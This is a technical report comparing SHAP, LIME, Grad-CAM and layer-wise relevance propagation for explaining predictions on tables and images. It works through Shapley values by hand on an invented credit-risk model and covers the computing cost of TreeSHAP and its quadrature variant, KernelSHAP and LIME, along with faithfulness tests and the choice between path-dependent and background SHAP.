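# Choosing among SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation for tables and images: cost, model compatibility and faithfulness

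## What the four methods compute and how cost and faithfulness are measured

Feature attribution techniques explain a single prediction of a trained machine learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. Four of the best known are SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), all introduced between 2015 and 2017. A bank might use one to find out which entries in an application lowered a credit score, and a hospital might use one to find out which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

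The choice of method for explaining a trained model's prediction matters because the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods also require different access to the model. SHAP and LIME can work from predictions alone, which are all that a model behind a company's web interface provides. Grad-CAM and LRP require access to a neural network's internals. Running times range from a fraction of a second to days.

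In this report, an *attribution* is a list of scores, one per feature. A *feature* is whatever receives a score, which can be a column of a table, a pixel, or a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. A *model call* runs the model once on one input to get a prediction, which is always a single number (for a classifier with many classes, the score of one class). A *backward pass* goes through a neural network from output to input and computes either gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, or, in LRP, a quantity called relevance. *Background data* are rows or images that supply stand-in values for features treated as missing.

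*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature a signed score. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction over the background data. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, needs only the model's predictions.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which alters the input many times, collects the model's predictions and fits a small linear model to them, giving more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. LIME, too, needs only the model's predictions.

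Grad-CAM returns a coarse heat map of the image regions that raise the score of one class. For the network VGG, the map is 14 by 14 cells. The original method, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, requires a convolutional network and the activations and gradients at one of its convolutional layers.

LRP is the oldest of the four methods. It starts from the model's output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share, which is positive for evidence that the class is present and negative for evidence against it. The shares add up to the output at every layer, a property called conservation. The method needs access to all the layers. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines LRP as a set of constraints that many different algorithms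 can satisfy. Conservation alone therefore does not determine the scores, and the user has to choose a rule for splitting relevance.

| Method | What the scores mean | Access needed | Work per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (as KernelSHAP) | Signed; sum to the prediction minus the average prediction | Predictions only, plus background data | Many model calls |
| LIME | Signed coefficients of a local linear model; no guaranteed sum | Predictions only, plus a way to alter the input | Many model calls |
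| Grad-CAM | Coarse map of positive evidence for one class | Activations and gradients at one convolutional layer | One model call and part of a backward pass |
| LRP | Signed; sum to the model's output | Weights and activations of every layer | One model call and one backward pass |

### The Shapley value by hand

SHAP scores are Shapley values. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint payoff among players who had earned it together. For an explanation, the features take the place of the players and the prediction takes the place of the payoff. A *coalition* S is a subset of features treated as present while the others count as missing, and v(S) is the model's prediction in that situation. For a set N of d features, the score of feature i is

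$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i joins coalition S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the features are added in random order. So the Shapley value is the feature's average effect on the prediction over all possible orders.

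Take an invented model that estimates, in percent, the risk that a borrower will default. It starts at 10. It adds 20 points for a late payment in the past year, 10 for a new job, and 30 for a high card balance, but the 30 only count if the borrower has also paid late. This borrower has all three, so the prediction is 70. If "missing" simply means "no", the eight coalitions give:

| Features present | Prediction |
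|---|---|
| none | 10 |
| late payment | 30 |
| new job | 20 |
| high balance | 10 |
| late payment, new job | 40 |
| late payment, high balance | 60 |
| new job, high balance | 20 |
| all three | 70 |

With three features, the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each coalition of one, and 1/3 for joining the coalition of two. The high balance adds nothing to the empty coalition, 30 after the late payment, nothing after the new job, and 30 after both, so its score is 0/3 + 30/6 + 0/6 + 30/3 = 15. The late payment adds 20 without the high balance and 50 with it, so its score is 20/3 + 20/6 + 50/6 + 50/3 = 35. The new job adds 10 to every coalition, so its score is 10. The three scores sum to 60, which is the prediction of 70 minus the starting value of 10. The 30 points that require both a late payment and a high balance are split equally between those two features.

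Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is fixed, this is the only additive attribution with three properties: the scores add up to the prediction, a feature absent from the input gets zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three properties.

Evaluating every coalition quickly becomes impractical because each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. Three features make 8, 20 make about a million (2^20), and 30 make about a billion (2^30). At a thousandth of a second per coalition, 20 features take about 17 minutes and 30 take more than 12 days. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact enumeration at around 20 features. Beyond that, software either samples coalitions, as KernelSHAP does, or uses the model's structure, as TreeSHAP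 does for decision trees.

### Filling in a missing feature

Features can rarely be left out of a model's input. A model trained on ten columns expects ten values, so removing "age" from a row means putting something else in its place. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, that simulate removing features. The replacements it lists include zeros, default values, blurred pixels, values drawn from data and the output of a generative model. LIME greys out patches of an image, and KernelSHAP takes values from background rows.

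The attributions depend on the values used to fill the gaps. If those values come from a reference borrower who has also paid late, the late payment can no longer account for any difference between the two people, so its score drops from 35 to 0. The high balance rises from 15 to 30 and the new job stays at 10. Averaging over both reference borrowers as background data gives 22.5 for the high balance, 17.5 for the late payment and 10 for the new job. In both cases the high balance replaces the late payment as the top feature, although the model and the borrower are the same. All three sets of attributions are correct, because each is relative to different reference data.

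Using a single reference row takes little compute because each coalition then needs only one model call. But tabular data rarely contain a neutral reference point, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), and moving from zero to the mean or the median can shift the attribution substantially. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a person of exactly average height and weight gets a score of zero for both features when the reference is a row of average values, however heavily the model relies on them. Averaging over many background rows reduces this problem but adds some randomness. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that repeated runs with different background data can produce different explanations of the same prediction.

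Correlated columns cause a worse problem. Default KernelSHAP breaks the links between kept and filled values, as *RelShap* (2026) describes. If it keeps an applicant's age of 19 and draws "years in work" from a random background row, the model may have to score a 19-year-old with 30 years of experience. Such completed inputs may look like nothing in the data, so the model's output for them is extrapolation. One alternative is to draw only values that fit the features already present. However, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* shows on a linear model that this can give a feature with a coefficient of zero, which the model ignores, as much credit as a correlated feature that the model uses.

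Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the realistic kind of filling, then assumed independent features to make the computation easier, so the ambiguity was there from the start. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that the versions differ so much that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning. That seems right as a warning to users, because the theorem singles out one attribution only after someone has chosen v(S), and most of the disagreement comes from that choice.

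Grad-CAM and LRP don't remove any part of the input and need no background data. LRP still makes an implicit comparison. Lundberg and Lee treat it as equivalent to DeepLIFT with every reference activation set to zero. DeepLIFT is a related backward method that measures activations against a reference.

### Counting the cost

When SHAP and LIME are used as query-only methods, their running time is the number of model calls times the time per call. KernelSHAP needs roughly one call per sampled coalition per background row. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a SHAP analysis of data from a Hubble Space Telescope camera, used 250 randomly sampled observations as background data, and the SHAP documentation suggests 100 to 1,000. With 2,000 coalitions and 100 background rows, one explanation needs 200,000 calls. That takes a little over three minutes at one millisecond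 per call and more than two days at one second per call. Running many inputs through the model in one batch reduces the time per call but not the number of calls.

LIME calls the model once for each altered input, and the user chooses how many to use. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 samples in under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took them around 10 minutes. Modern hardware is far faster, but the difference, a factor of 200 or more, shows how much LIME's running time can depend on the speed of the model.

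Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass per image, and Sarpong and Commey count one forward and one backward pass for LRP. These counts don't grow with the number of features, so a network with 50,000 input pixels needs the same number of passes as one with 20 input columns, although each pass takes more computation in a bigger network.

### Faithfulness, the deletion test and localization

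*Faithfulness* is how well an attribution reflects what the model actually uses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can be implausible but still useful for finding a fault in the model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. These are poor grounds for identifying a nurse, but the maps were informative about the network, because 78% of the doctors in its training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. A map centred on a stethoscope would have looked more sensible but hidden this fault. After the researchers rebalanced the images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

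Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judges cannot grade faithfulness, since anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree, because an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. Without a ground truth to check against, researchers use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

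One common proxy is the *deletion test* from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which removes features from highest score to lowest and tracks the prediction. A steep early fall, and so a small area under the curve, counts as a good result. On the invented borrower, removing features in Shapley order (late payment, high balance, new job) takes the prediction from 70 to 20, 20 and 10, an average height of 26.7 with straight lines between the points. The reverse order gives 70, 60, 30 and 10, an average of 43.3, so the test clearly separates a good ranking from a bad one. But removing the new job before the high balance gives 70, 20, 10 and 10, an average of 23.3. This beats the exact Shapley order because the high balance has no effect once the late payment is gone. The test therefore measures how well features are ordered for removal, which is slightly different from how fairly credit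 is divided among them.

The deletion test also has to replace the pixels it removes. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant value. Their insertion test, which adds pixels instead, starts from a blurred image because a model might classify an oval patch on a blank canvas as a balloon.

*Localization* measures how well an image attribution matches the location of the labelled object. In the simplest version, the pointing game, a person draws a box around the object, and the attribution scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the box. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, an attribution that correctly highlights the road counts as a miss. Conversely, an attribution that covers the car perfectly gets a full score even when the classifier relied on the road.

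## Boosted trees on a table: exact SHAP values

A decision tree sends each row of a table through a series of conditions, such as "income above 30,000", until the row reaches a *leaf*, which holds a number. A *tree ensemble* adds up or averages the numbers from many trees. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, and libraries such as XGBoost and LightGBM can build thousands of them. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) cite comparisons from 2022 and 2024 in which boosted trees tended to beat neural networks on large or irregular tables. Boosted trees are also unusually easy to explain with SHAP because software can compute Shapley values directly from the trees, without sampling coalitions and usually within milliseconds per row.

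### Why trees avoid the exponential cost

If a model is the sum of two parts, a feature's Shapley value for the whole model is the sum of its Shapley values for the parts. A tree ensemble is a sum of trees, and each tree is a sum of leaves, since a leaf contributes its number when the row reaches it and zero otherwise. Software can therefore compute Shapley values one leaf at a time and add up the results.

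Whether a row reaches a leaf depends only on the columns tested along the path from the top of the tree (the root) to that leaf, so every other column scores zero for that leaf. In a tree of depth 6, a path tests at most six columns, so each leaf has at most 64 coalitions, whether the table has 10 columns or 784.

The exact calculation only works on the raw sum of the trees' outputs. A boosted classifier usually turns that sum, a log-odds, into a probability in a last step, so its SHAP scores normally explain the log-odds. A score of 0.7 means the column roughly doubled the odds, which can be a large or a tiny change in probability.

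### TreeSHAP on a tree of depth 2

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced the TreeSHAP algorithm with a toy model of disease risk. The predicted risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The tree splits first on fever, then on cough in both branches, and a quarter of the training rows end in each of the four leaves. The average prediction is 20, so the explanation for a patient with both symptoms must account for the remaining 60 points.

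When a feature is missing, TreeSHAP follows both branches of the split and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. With both features missing, the result is the average prediction, 20. When only fever is known, TreeSHAP follows the fever branch and weights the two cough branches equally, which gives 40. Cough alone also gives 40, and both together give 80. Fever adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes after cough, so its score is the average, 30. Cough also scores 30.

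The algorithm computes this result without listing coalitions. It traverses the tree once and tracks how much of the weight from coalitions of each size reaches each leaf. It tracks each size separately because the Shapley formula weights them differently. In this example, only the leaf with value 80 contributes. Adding fever raises the weight reaching that leaf from 1/4 to 1/2 if cough is missing, and from 1/2 to 1 if cough is present. The average increase is 3/8, and 3/8 of 80 is 30.

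An older method, named after its inventor, Saabas, considers only the order in which the tree happens to split. It gives fever 20 points (the prediction rises from 20 to 40) and cough 40 (from 40 to 80). Lundberg and colleagues then change the model so that cough adds another 10 points on its own, and the new tree splits on cough first. Saabas's method now gives cough 25 and fever 40, so the score for cough has fallen although cough now affects the prediction more. The Shapley value for cough moves in the right direction, to 35, with fever at 30.

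### What the cost depends on

TreeSHAP takes on the order of TLD² steps per row, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the maximum depth. Each leaf has up to D features on its path, and computing each feature's score takes up to D steps. With M columns, direct enumeration takes on the order of TL2^M steps. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 on 100 columns, TreeSHAP takes about 100 million steps and direct enumeration about 10^36. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction of an XGBoost model of this size in 0.08 seconds.

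TLD² does not include the number of columns. A wide table can still lead to bigger trees, but the width itself adds almost no computing time.

Several later algorithms reduce the D² factor or make better use of hardware. GPUTreeSHAP splits the work into root-to-leaf paths and packs paths of similar length together, so that a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many at once. Linear TreeSHAP rewrites the calculation as arithmetic on polynomials and reduces the computation per tree from LD² to LD. However, it requires a matrix inversion that magnifies rounding errors so much that the results are useless on deep trees. Li and colleagues measured numerical errors up to 10^15 times larger than those of their own stable algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap.

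### Shapley values as an integral

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) rewrites the Shapley value using random arrival times. Each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in a random order, as the Shapley value requires. If feature i arrives at time p, every other feature has already arrived with probability p, independently of the rest. The Shapley value is therefore the average effect of adding feature i when the others are each present with probability p, averaged over p.

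For one leaf, the effect has a simple form. Let a be the leaf's contribution when every feature is missing, which is its value times the share of training rows that reach it. Let q_j be the factor by which that contribution changes when feature j becomes present. If the row meets the leaf's conditions on j, then q_j is 1 divided by the share of rows that pass those conditions along the path. If the row fails them, q_j is 0. The leaf's part of feature i's score is

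$$\phi_i = a\,(q_i-1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j\neq i}\bigl(1-p+p\,q_j\bigr)\,dp$$

where the product runs over the other features on the path. In the fever tree, the leaf holding 80 has a = 80 × 1/4 = 20, and both factors are 2. The score for fever is 20 × (2 − 1) times the integral of 1 + p, which is 1.5. That gives 30 again.

The expression inside the integral is a polynomial in p, so Gauss-Legendre quadrature can integrate it exactly. This method evaluates the function at a few fixed points and takes a weighted sum, and with n points it is exact for every polynomial up to degree 2n − 1. One point, p = 0.5, is enough for the fever tree. Quadrature-TreeSHAP always uses eight, which is mathematically exact as long as no path tests more than 16 different features. Ten of the twelve models in the paper's benchmark meet that condition. The other two have up to 18 and 48 features on a path, so eight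 points give an approximation, but Wettenstein and colleagues found that the error stayed below single-precision resolution.

TreeGrad-Shap and the method of Wettenstein and colleagues do algebraically the same computation for single-feature scores. TreeGrad-Shap uses a number of points that grows with the model, while Wettenstein and colleagues fixed the number at eight, which suits processors that apply one instruction to several numbers at once. They also extended the method to interactions between features.

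### Twelve models, 1,000 rows each

The benchmark covers four datasets, with a small, a large and a "sparse" XGBoost model for each. The sparse models can grow deep but have at most 512 leaves per tree. Wettenstein and colleagues explained 1,000 rows with each model, on an Intel Xeon processor (CPU) and on an Nvidia V100 GPU. Five of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Columns | Trees | Depth | Leaves per tree | TreeSHAP, CPU | Quadrature, CPU | GPUTreeSHAP | Quadrature, GPU |
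|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, small | 784 | 100 | 6 | 57.5 | 0.046 s | 0.021 s | 0.023 s | 0.012 s |
| Forest cover, large | 54 | 8,000 | 16 | 2.4 | 0.178 s | 0.031 s | 0.036 s | 0.019 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, sparse | 784 | 1,000 | 52 | 412.4 | 8.3 s | 0.78 s | not supported | 0.37 s |
| California housing, large | 8 | 1,000 | 16 | 3,702.8 | 29.0 s | 7.7 s | 8.4 s | 2.7 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, large | 784 | 10,000 | 16 | 295.7 | 51.8 s | 5.6 s | 14.1 s | 2.4 s |

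Running time depends on the total number of leaves and their depth, so the number of columns or trees is a poor guide to it. With the older TreeSHAP on a CPU, the small model on 784 columns took 0.046 seconds and the large model on 8 columns took 29 seconds, about 630 times as long. The forest cover model has 8,000 trees but took less than a fifth of a second, because its trees have only 2.4 leaves on average.

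TLD² predicts a factor of about 4,600 between the small Fashion-MNIST model and the housing model, which overstates the gap. This is probably because the housing table has only eight columns, so its 16-level paths split on the same columns repeatedly, while TreeSHAP tracks each feature on a path only once. The formula is best treated as an upper limit.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP was faster than TreeSHAP on all twelve models on the CPU, by a factor of 1.06 to 10.59 with a median of 3.84. On the GPU, it was 1.84 to 6.95 times faster than GPUTreeSHAP wherever the older program could run. The speedup hardly matters for a small model that already took only a few milliseconds per thousand rows, but for a million rows it cuts the CPU time of the biggest Fashion-MNIST model from over 14 hours to about an hour and a half.

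The number of columns does affect computing time for pairwise *interaction values*, which separate the joint effect of two features from their individual effects. In the fever tree, each symptom has an effect of 20 by itself, and the other 20 points come from the combination. Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm for these values repeats the calculation for each column. On the small Fashion-MNIST model, interaction values for 100 rows took 15.5 seconds, while ordinary scores for 1,000 rows took 0.046 seconds. Quadrature-TreeSHAP reduced the 15.5 seconds to 2.1 on the CPU. On the GPU, GPUTreeSHAP was still faster for interactions on three of the eleven models timed with both methods.

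### Deep trees and the current XGBoost release

The quadrature version's numerical stability is arguably a more important improvement than its speed. Wettenstein and colleagues gradually raised the maximum depth of the sparse Fashion-MNIST model and checked whether the scores still summed to the prediction minus the average. TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32. It adds and subtracts coefficients that grow like binomial coefficients, which reach about 600 million for 32 features, so the rounding errors can be larger than the small final result. The quadrature version multiplies positive numbers of moderate size, and its error stayed tiny at every depth tested.

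A depth limit of 6 or even 16 safely avoids this problem. Limiting only the number of leaves does not, because trees can still grow deep. The sparse model reached depth 52 with at most 512 leaves per tree. Anyone who used an older release to compute SHAP values for a model that deep should check that the values add up.

XGBoost switched to the new method in version 3.3.0, released on 17 June 2026, to improve numerical stability and speed, according to its release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*. Version 3.4.0 followed on 4 August with support for deeper trees in the GPU code and a fix for SHAP on one generation of Nvidia hardware, according to *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)*. Users don't have to change anything, because the prediction option `pred_contribs` now runs the quadrature code on both CPU and GPU, as XGBoost's *Prediction* page documents. The Python package shap also uses the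 new method, because it passes XGBoost models to XGBoost's own code for this version of SHAP.

### Path-dependent or background values

Exact SHAP values are calculated without approximation, but they still depend on how missing features are handled, and there are two common methods for trees. *Path-dependent* SHAP, the version above, sends the row down both branches when a split uses a missing feature, weighting each branch by its share of the training rows. It needs no background data because the tree already stores these counts (SHAP, *Census income classification with XGBoost*). *Background* SHAP, or interventional SHAP, fills in missing features with values from background rows, as KernelSHAP does by default. The two methods agree when the columns are independent, as in the fever example.

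They can disagree when columns are correlated. Suppose a tree predicts a default risk of 80 for borrowers with both a late payment and a high card balance, and 0 for everyone else. Among 100 training borrowers, 40 have both, 40 have neither, 10 have only a late payment and 10 only a high balance. The average prediction is 32, and the borrower in question has both. The tree can split on either column first without changing any prediction. With all 100 borrowers as background data, the coalitions and scores are:

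| | Path-dependent, late payment split first | Path-dependent, high balance split first | Background, either tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, nothing present | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Only late payment present | 64 | 40 | 40 |
| Only high balance present | 40 | 64 | 40 |
| Both present | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| **Score of late payment** | **36** | **12** | **24** |
| **Score of high balance** | **12** | **36** | **24** |

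In the tree that splits on late payment first, 40 of the 50 borrowers below the late-payment branch have a high balance, so a late payment alone gives 80 × 40/50 = 64. If only the high balance is present, the calculation gives the two branches at the root equal weight because half of all borrowers have paid late, even though 80% of borrowers with a high balance have done so. The correlation therefore affects the result only when the feature present is the one the tree splits on first.

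The two trees make identical predictions for every possible applicant, yet the late payment is the main reason for a refusal in one explanation and the card balance is in the other. This is a serious defect for anyone who has to give a borrower the main reason. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs a similar pair of trees that compute the same function and are almost indistinguishable by the purity measures used in training. A slight change in the data could therefore plausibly determine which tree a bank gets.

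Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that when columns are correlated, path-dependent values can remain different from background values no matter how many rows there are. They also found substantial differences between the two in simulations.

Apart from convenience, the main argument for path-dependent values is that background values rely on unrealistic rows. In the example, background SHAP assigns a low balance to half of the late payers, although only a fifth of them have one. Li and colleagues choose the path-dependent version for this reason, and cite earlier work arguing that explanations based on such rows can be manipulated. They describe the path-dependent version as a convenient way to approximate filling gaps with realistic values.

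Path-dependent SHAP can be a poor approximation, though. In the borrower example, realistic filling would give 64 for either feature alone, and so 24 points to each. Path-dependent SHAP gives them 36 and 12, which matches neither alternative. Liu and colleagues also defend the unrealistic rows when the aim is to understand the model itself, because its behaviour outside the data can be of interest too. They distinguish this from using the model to learn about the world, where predictions for impossible rows are a problem.

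Path-dependent values used to require much less computation than values based on background data. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the original background algorithm for trees does work for every pair of explained row and background row. With 100 background rows and trees of depth 6, their formulas imply about 17 times the work of the path-dependent version. Newer algorithms process the two sets of rows separately. Liu and colleagues' FastPD, for example, stores summaries of the background data in the tree and looks them up for each explained row. For a tree of depth 6 that splits on six columns, with 1,000 rows of each kind, this reduces the computation from 384 million steps to about 8 million. FastPD's computation grows exponentially with depth and with the number of columns a tree uses, so the advantage disappears on deep trees.

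Background values are the better choice for explaining or contesting a single decision, because they depend only on the model's predictions and on background data the user can specify. Path-dependent values are fine for a first look at a large dataset, or when the columns are close to independent. XGBoost's built-in SHAP values are path-dependent, so a user who wants background values has to compute them with another tool.

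Shapley values do not always give the best order for the deletion test, as in the example of the invented borrower. Li and colleagues prove more generally that no method whose attributions add when models are added, as Shapley values do, can reliably identify the set of features that maximises the prediction while the remaining features minimise it. Their alternative, TreeGrad-Ranker, searches for such a set directly. It does significantly better on the deletion and insertion tests, which is expected because its objective is close to what those tests measure.

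### Exact values for other structured models

The integral works for trees and for any other model where the value of a coalition is a product with one factor per feature, or a weighted sum of such products. Suppose one feature doubles a patient's odds of a disease and another triples them, starting from odds of 1. The first feature's score is (2 − 1) times the integral of 1 + 2p from 0 to 1, which is 2. The second feature's score is (3 − 1) times the integral of 1 + p over the same range, which is 3. The scores sum to 5, the rise in the odds from 1 to 6.

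Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, use this to compute background SHAP values for several standard models:

- Poisson regression and other models that predict the logarithm of an average
- logistic regression and naive Bayes, if the user explains the odds
- Cox models, which predict how quickly patients die or relapse
- kernel models that compare a row with each training row, column by column.

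With d features, d/2 evaluation points (rounded up) give exact values. The user can also set a tolerance, and the method computes beforehand how many points guarantee it.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the guarantee on four kinds of model with 50 to 1,000 features, using 100 explanations for each kind and size. At 1,000 features, exact values need 500 points. To keep the error to at most one in a million, the guarantee required a median of 4 points for kernel regression, 24 for Poisson regression, 30 for naive Bayes and 43 for logistic regression. The actual error never exceeded 8 in a billion, and 14 points or fewer would always have been enough. A kernel model with 1,000 features took 0.055 seconds per explanation on a CPU, compared with 79 seconds for an earlier exact method.

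The largest test used a 396,065-feature Cox model of brain tumour patients. Each explanation took 0.36 seconds on a GPU at the same tolerance, compared with 311 seconds with the full number of points, so this method is also practical for very wide tables. The guarantee covers integration error but not errors from rounding or unrepresentative background rows. For logistic regression, the scores explain odds or log-odds, because exact Shapley values for the probability are computationally intractable in general.

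### LIME on the same trees

LIME explains a tree ensemble as it would any other model, by calling it thousands of times. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) compared the running times of LIME and TreeSHAP on XGBoost models with random data. LIME took considerably longer, and the gap widened as the number of rows and columns grew. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports the same comparison on a server with four virtual processors and uses SHAP for a dataset of about a million rows.

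Both works need an explanation for every row of a dataset, so the difference becomes a problem. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes one use, a fairness audit in which a second classifier is trained to predict a person's protected attribute, such as gender, from the SHAP scores of the first model's decisions. If it does better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently, even when equal shares of each group get a favourable outcome.

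*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports that SHAP was much slower than LIME, but its SHAP times are very unlikely to come from TreeSHAP. It gives 30 to 90 seconds per row for SHAP and about 0.1 seconds for LIME, with a total of 27.6 days of server time for SHAP across all its datasets and models. The slowest model in Wettenstein and colleagues' benchmark took 0.052 seconds per row with the old algorithm, almost 600 times less than 30 seconds. A practitioner who reads that SHAP is slow therefore needs to know which version was timed.

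By a rough count, TreeSHAP takes fewer steps than LIME unless the trees are large. One prediction takes up to D steps in a tree of depth D, so LIME with 5,000 altered rows takes up to 5,000 × D steps per tree. TreeSHAP takes L × D² steps for a tree with L leaves, which is fewer as long as L × D is below 5,000. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, so L × D is at most 384. For the large housing model, L × D is about 59,000, so in theory LIME would take fewer steps than the old TreeSHAP. Even so, TreeSHAP took 0.029 seconds per row on that model, less than the 0.1 seconds reported for LIME, though on different hardware.

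LIME's longer running time brings little benefit. In *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020), a study of models that predict the outcome of business processes, LIME and SHAP were about equally faithful. LIME's stability varied from row to row, probably because it samples its altered inputs at random. Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't sample, so repeated runs on the same model and row give the same values.

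The remaining reasons to use LIME on boosted trees are practical. The trees may sit behind an interface that returns only predictions, or inside a longer pipeline whose final output needs explaining. A team may also want one method for comparing trees with other kinds of model. If the system is inaccessible, an alternative is to train a new tree ensemble to imitate it and run TreeSHAP on the copy. The explanations are then fast to compute, but they describe the copy, so their accuracy for the original depends on how closely the copy imitates it.

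## A wide table and a model open only to queries: KernelSHAP and LIME

TreeSHAP needs access to the trees. KernelSHAP and LIME are the alternatives for a model that returns only predictions, such as a credit-scoring service that a bank buys from a supplier.

Suppose a table has 500 columns and each model call takes 0.1 milliseconds. With default settings, KernelSHAP takes about 30 seconds to explain one row using 100 background rows, while LIME takes half a second. Both methods fit a weighted linear model to the predictions, but their coefficients measure different things. On a table this wide, the default number of samples is too small to score every column reliably.

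### KernelSHAP: Shapley values from a regression

Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients of one particular weighted regression over coalitions are the Shapley values. For a row with d columns, KernelSHAP works as follows:

1. Call the model on the row and on every background row, which gives the prediction and the average prediction.
2. Draw a coalition S, the set of columns that keep the row's own values.
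3. Fill the other columns from each background row in turn, call the model on every completed row, and average the results. This average is v(S).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of coalitions.
5. Find the scores that minimise the weighted squared error below, among all scores that add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

$$\sum_S w(S)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

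The weight w(S), called the Shapley kernel, is largest for coalitions that are almost empty or almost full. With 500 columns, the single-column coalitions together carry 125 times the total weight of the 250-column coalitions. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) analyses a sampling version of KernelSHAP that draws coalitions with probability proportional to w(S), then weights each draw equally in the regression.

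With the three features of the invented borrower, each of the six partial coalitions has a weight of 1/3. The Shapley values were 35 for the late payment, 15 for the high balance and 10 for the new job. These scores fit two of the six coalitions exactly and overestimate the other four by 15 points each. No other scores that sum to 60 give a smaller squared error, so the regression returns the same values as the full Shapley formula.

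### LIME: a linear model on quartiles

The table version of LIME differs from the image version in how it alters the input. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the default procedure for numerical columns:

1. Divide each column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data.
2. To create a new row, pick a bin at random for every column, independently of the other columns, and draw a value inside that bin from a truncated bell curve.
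3. Call the model on the new row.
4. Record a 1 for each column whose new value lies in the same bin as the explained row's value, and a 0 for each column where it does not.
5. Give the new row the weight exp(−m/2ν²), where m is the number of zeros and ν is the *kernel width*.
6. After repeating steps 2 to 5 for all samples, fit a weighted linear model that predicts the model's output from the zeros and ones.

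The current LIME documentation gives defaults of 5,000 samples and a kernel width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. LIME's linear model is a ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero.

For the borrower, LIME's weights produce different scores from the Shapley kernel. Suppose half of the training borrowers have each attribute, so that LIME switches each one on or off with equal probability. The default kernel width is then 1.3, and each attribute that differs from the borrower's multiplies a sample's weight by 0.74. With many samples and no ridge penalty, the late payment scores 37.2, the high balance 17.2 and the new job 10. These scores add up to 64.4, and the linear model predicts a risk of 64.5 for the borrower, compared with the original model's 70. The late payment and the high balance each get 57% of their 30-point joint effect, because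 the other attribute is present in 57% of the samples by weight, whereas Shapley values always split such an effect in half.

| | KernelSHAP | LIME for tables |
|---|---|---|
| A column coded 1 | Keeps the row's exact value | Has a value from the same quartile |
| A column coded 0 | Takes its value from a background row | Has a value from another quartile |
| Sampling | Mostly very small and very large coalitions | Each column independently, with one in four matching |
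| Weights | Fixed by the Shapley formula | Fall with the number of differing columns, at a rate the user sets |
| Sum of scores | Prediction minus average prediction | No fixed total |
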